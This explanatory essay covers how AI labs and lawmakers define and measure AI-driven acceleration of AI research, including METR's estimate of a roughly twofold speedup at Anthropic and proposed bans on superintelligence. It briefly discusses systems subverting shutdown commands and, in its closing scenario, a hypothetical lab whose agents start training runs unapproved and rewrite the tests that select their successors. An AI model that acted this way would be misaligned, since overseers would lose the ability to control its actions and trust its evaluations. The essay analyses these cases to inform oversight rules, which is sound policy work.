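OpenAI set a much higher threshold for its top level. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches *High* if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches *Critical* if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time for a generational improvement in models to a fifth of the 2024 time and sustains that for several months. A laboratory that had doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's condition on speed but fall well short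 of OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. One applies when AI has helped make progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The other applies when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. "Substantially" leaves a lot of room for judgement, but Anthropic's attempt to measure against its own threshold shows that a precise number doesn't remove the problem.

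### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself.

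Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{index points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{index points gained per year before}} \approx 1.9$$

If Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year, for example, they now gain about 19. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

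METR could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the public ones by using the date on which most Anthropic employees got access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. A single jump would lift all later scores by the same amount, whereas a faster rate would make the gap above the old trend keep growing. The newer internal models fit a faster rate better, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card.

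The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean very little had changed.

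When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They based this judgement partly on non-public evidence.

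METR's result is also hard to apply to Anthropic's threshold. METR compared the recent pace with the average pace in one earlier period, but the policy, as Cotra paraphrases it, uses the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had once sustained a pace 20 per cent above that period's average, an acceleration of 1.9 would be about 1.6 by the policy's standard. METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

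### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

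The 80 per cent applies to the increase, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8. If the causes multiply rather than add, the figure is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the speedup due to AI at about 1.7.

On either calculation, AI alone has not doubled the pace. Anthropic's wording does not seem to require that, since its test is whether the whole acceleration is plausibly due to AI. A rule that did require it would take effect later. If AI's share of the acceleration is 80 per cent and the causes are treated as multipliers, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.4 times the old one.

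In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect, estimating on average that the best internal model sped up their work about twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The estimate does fit Cotra's model, in which doubling overall progress requires four to nine times as much labour, and perhaps ten times once the easier improvements have run out. But Cotra's calculation assumes that AI has doubled overall progress, so the match doesn't independently confirm that it has. Staff can also feel faster at tasks that contribute little to the next AI model.

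*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, now includes a comment on METR's findings that offers a rival explanation. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled its pace in 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. That acceleration was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but they sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were not yet good enough. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

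This is a serious objection because it explains the timing, the size of the change and the lower estimate for all developers combined. METR's conclusion is also compatible with it, at least for late 2025. The disagreement is about why the pace has stayed high since then. METR attributes this mostly to AI, but it can't publish its main reasons, so readers can't judge how well those reasons answer the objection.

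### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states in its opening summary that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

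METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it could disclose where a redaction mattered. That is much better than a company summarising its own data. But readers cannot examine the analysis behind METR's report, related by Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, of no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

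Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. The second reason has some force, since publishing a way to speed up AI research might defeat the purpose of measuring it. But it is a reason to keep the details from competitors, not from a regulator. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

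### When the estimate straddles the line

METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence before. In its May review of the company's February Risk Report, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe, but did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought the company's argument left out the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

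In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic called the speedup from AI significant but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the company's overall speedup did exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

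METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the acceleration assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models were low as of 15 July. It also found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. Both findings can hold because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

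Anthropic's position changed within days. In a filing of 2 November, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as over it (杨, 2026, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*). On 6 November Cotra, who had not worked on METR's study, concluded from its public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In the Mythos 5.2 system card of 9 November, Anthropic called its judgment that the model had not crossed the threshold "uncertain". In a filing the next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

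No new measurement of this kind could have settled the matter between July and November. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the verdict depends on which number the rule uses. If the rule requires confidence that the pace has doubled, the lower end, 1.5, applies, and Anthropic had not crossed the line. If it uses the best estimate, 1.9, Anthropic fell just short. If it requires confidence that the pace has *not* doubled, the upper end, 2.8, applies, and the line counts as crossed. An early warning should probably use the upper end, since a false alarm leads to some extra precautions, while a missed one means there is no warning at all. The rule-writers should choose the number before anyone sees the estimate.

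It is also unclear how a threshold on a whole company's pace could apply to a single model. Mythos 5.2 might contribute little to the next year's progress if a stronger model replaces it in two months. The company-wide judgement is more useful, and allowing for expected progress partly makes up for the index being slow to show a change. But this approach leaves Anthropic to make the forecast and decide whether it meets the company's own threshold.

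Anthropic may add a different kind of limit, based on who makes the decisions, which could apply at any pace. In the 2 November filing, the company said it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models fully autonomously without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if the technology allowed it. It was considering updating its policy to preserve human control.

### Do the laboratories disagree?

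Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speedup in its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term broadly, to mean AI helping to build its successors.

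AI can contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up. Suppose improvements are getting harder to find, so that a laboratory without AI would now progress at only 60 per cent of its old rate. If AI brings the rate back to 100 per cent, it accounts for 40 per cent of current progress, but the index keeps rising along the same straight line. METR's method would then give an acceleration of 1.0. Whether anything like this happened at Google is unknown, and Kavukcuoglu may have been talking about gains made after the October report.

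On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims are compatible because researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The importance of algorithms also doesn't show how much AI contributed, since either a person or an AI agent can find a better algorithm.

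Most of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from answering three different questions: whether progress is faster than before, how much of it depends on AI, and which input matters most. Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up by a factor of about two, while Google reports that its own has not. That difference could be real, perhaps because the companies adopted agents or reasoning training at different times. A proper comparison would require scoring both companies' models, including the unreleased ones, on the same index against the same baseline years.

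### Definitions in law

A company can revise its threshold when the wording causes trouble, as Anthropic did several times in 2026. A law is harder to change and applies to people who would rather not comply. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had established safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet public.

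*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary by Sanders and Casar, defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. The first covers a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that Sanders's office also described the ban as covering systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

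These thresholds are based on ability, and the summary's definition does not mention self-improvement. The definition might not cover a system that could build its own successors but was less capable than people in most other fields. The ban could also apply to a system that never contributed to AI research.

The magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI. The summary's wording makes this a reasonable worry. The definition only requires a system to *match* people, and only across a broad range of tasks, although "superintelligence" suggests a system far beyond them. It doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average adult or an expert, or how many tasks make a range broad, so a prosecutor and a defendant could each choose tasks that supported their case. For example, none of the models that Epoch AI tested on its own work met its standard for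 employees, but the same models might easily match an average adult on a hundred other written tasks.

The part about disempowerment is closer to the danger that Sanders and Casar describe, but inspectors can't test it directly and would have to infer it from other abilities, such as hacking or deception. The ability to subvert a shutdown command is easier to test, but a fairly weak agent might have it just because someone gave it permission to edit the shutdown script. In that case, removing the permission would do more good than banning the model.

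Casar has since called for something narrower. According to Reason, in November he described a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This targets the loop, but "builds" could cover anything from writing some of the training code to running the whole laboratory. On the loosest reading, every leading company would already be breaking the law. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully autonomously, so no company would be breaking it on the strictest reading.

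The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has begun a project on where to draw this line. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series, examines how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations are more practical to regulate than abilities, because the same model can be harmless as a coding assistant and much riskier when it is allowed to start training runs and edit the tests.

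### One laboratory under every rule

Suppose a lab's AI agents choose the data and settings for its next model and start the training runs without asking anyone. They may also rewrite the tests used to pick the best version. Managers set a goal once a year and approve each release. Progress is 1.6 times as fast as it was before AI helped much, and nobody expects it to speed up further. The agents are strong AI researchers, though not superhuman, and they match ordinary professionals at many kinds of office work.

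The table applies each wording to this laboratory. The last two rows are example rules on human decisions and on permissions, not quotations from any policy.

| Rule | Does it apply? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: progress twice as fast | No | The pace is 1.6, and nobody expects 2 |
| OpenAI (2025), High | Almost certainly | The agents do more than a good engineering assistant |
| OpenAI (2025), Critical | No | The pace is far below 5, and the agents are not superhuman |
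| Google DeepMind (2025), acceleration | Unclear | Whether 1.6 is "substantially" faster |
| Google DeepMind (2025), automation | Unclear | Whether the agents could replace a whole team, including whoever sets its direction |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Probably | The agents' office work, whether or not they do AI research |
| A ban on AI that builds better AI | Probably | Whether "builds" allows for yearly goals and a final approval |
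| A person must approve every training run | Yes, and the laboratory breaks it | The agents start runs themselves |
| No system may edit its successor's tests | Yes, and the laboratory breaks it | The agents have permission to do so |

If managers started approving every training run and removed the agents' permission to edit the tests, the laboratory would comply with the last two rules, and the verdicts on the two bans would probably stay the same. If AI instead raised the pace to 2.2, Anthropic's threshold would apply, but control of the tests would not change.

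A regulator who cares about both pace and control therefore needs more than one rule. Rules on permissions and approvals can apply without waiting for a year of benchmark scores. The measured pace could determine how strict the other rules are. For example, the law could require outside review of every training run once the upper end of the estimate passes 2. It would also need to say what happens if the index saturates or a company withholds the data. Otherwise a company could avoid the stricter rules by making its progress impossible to measure.
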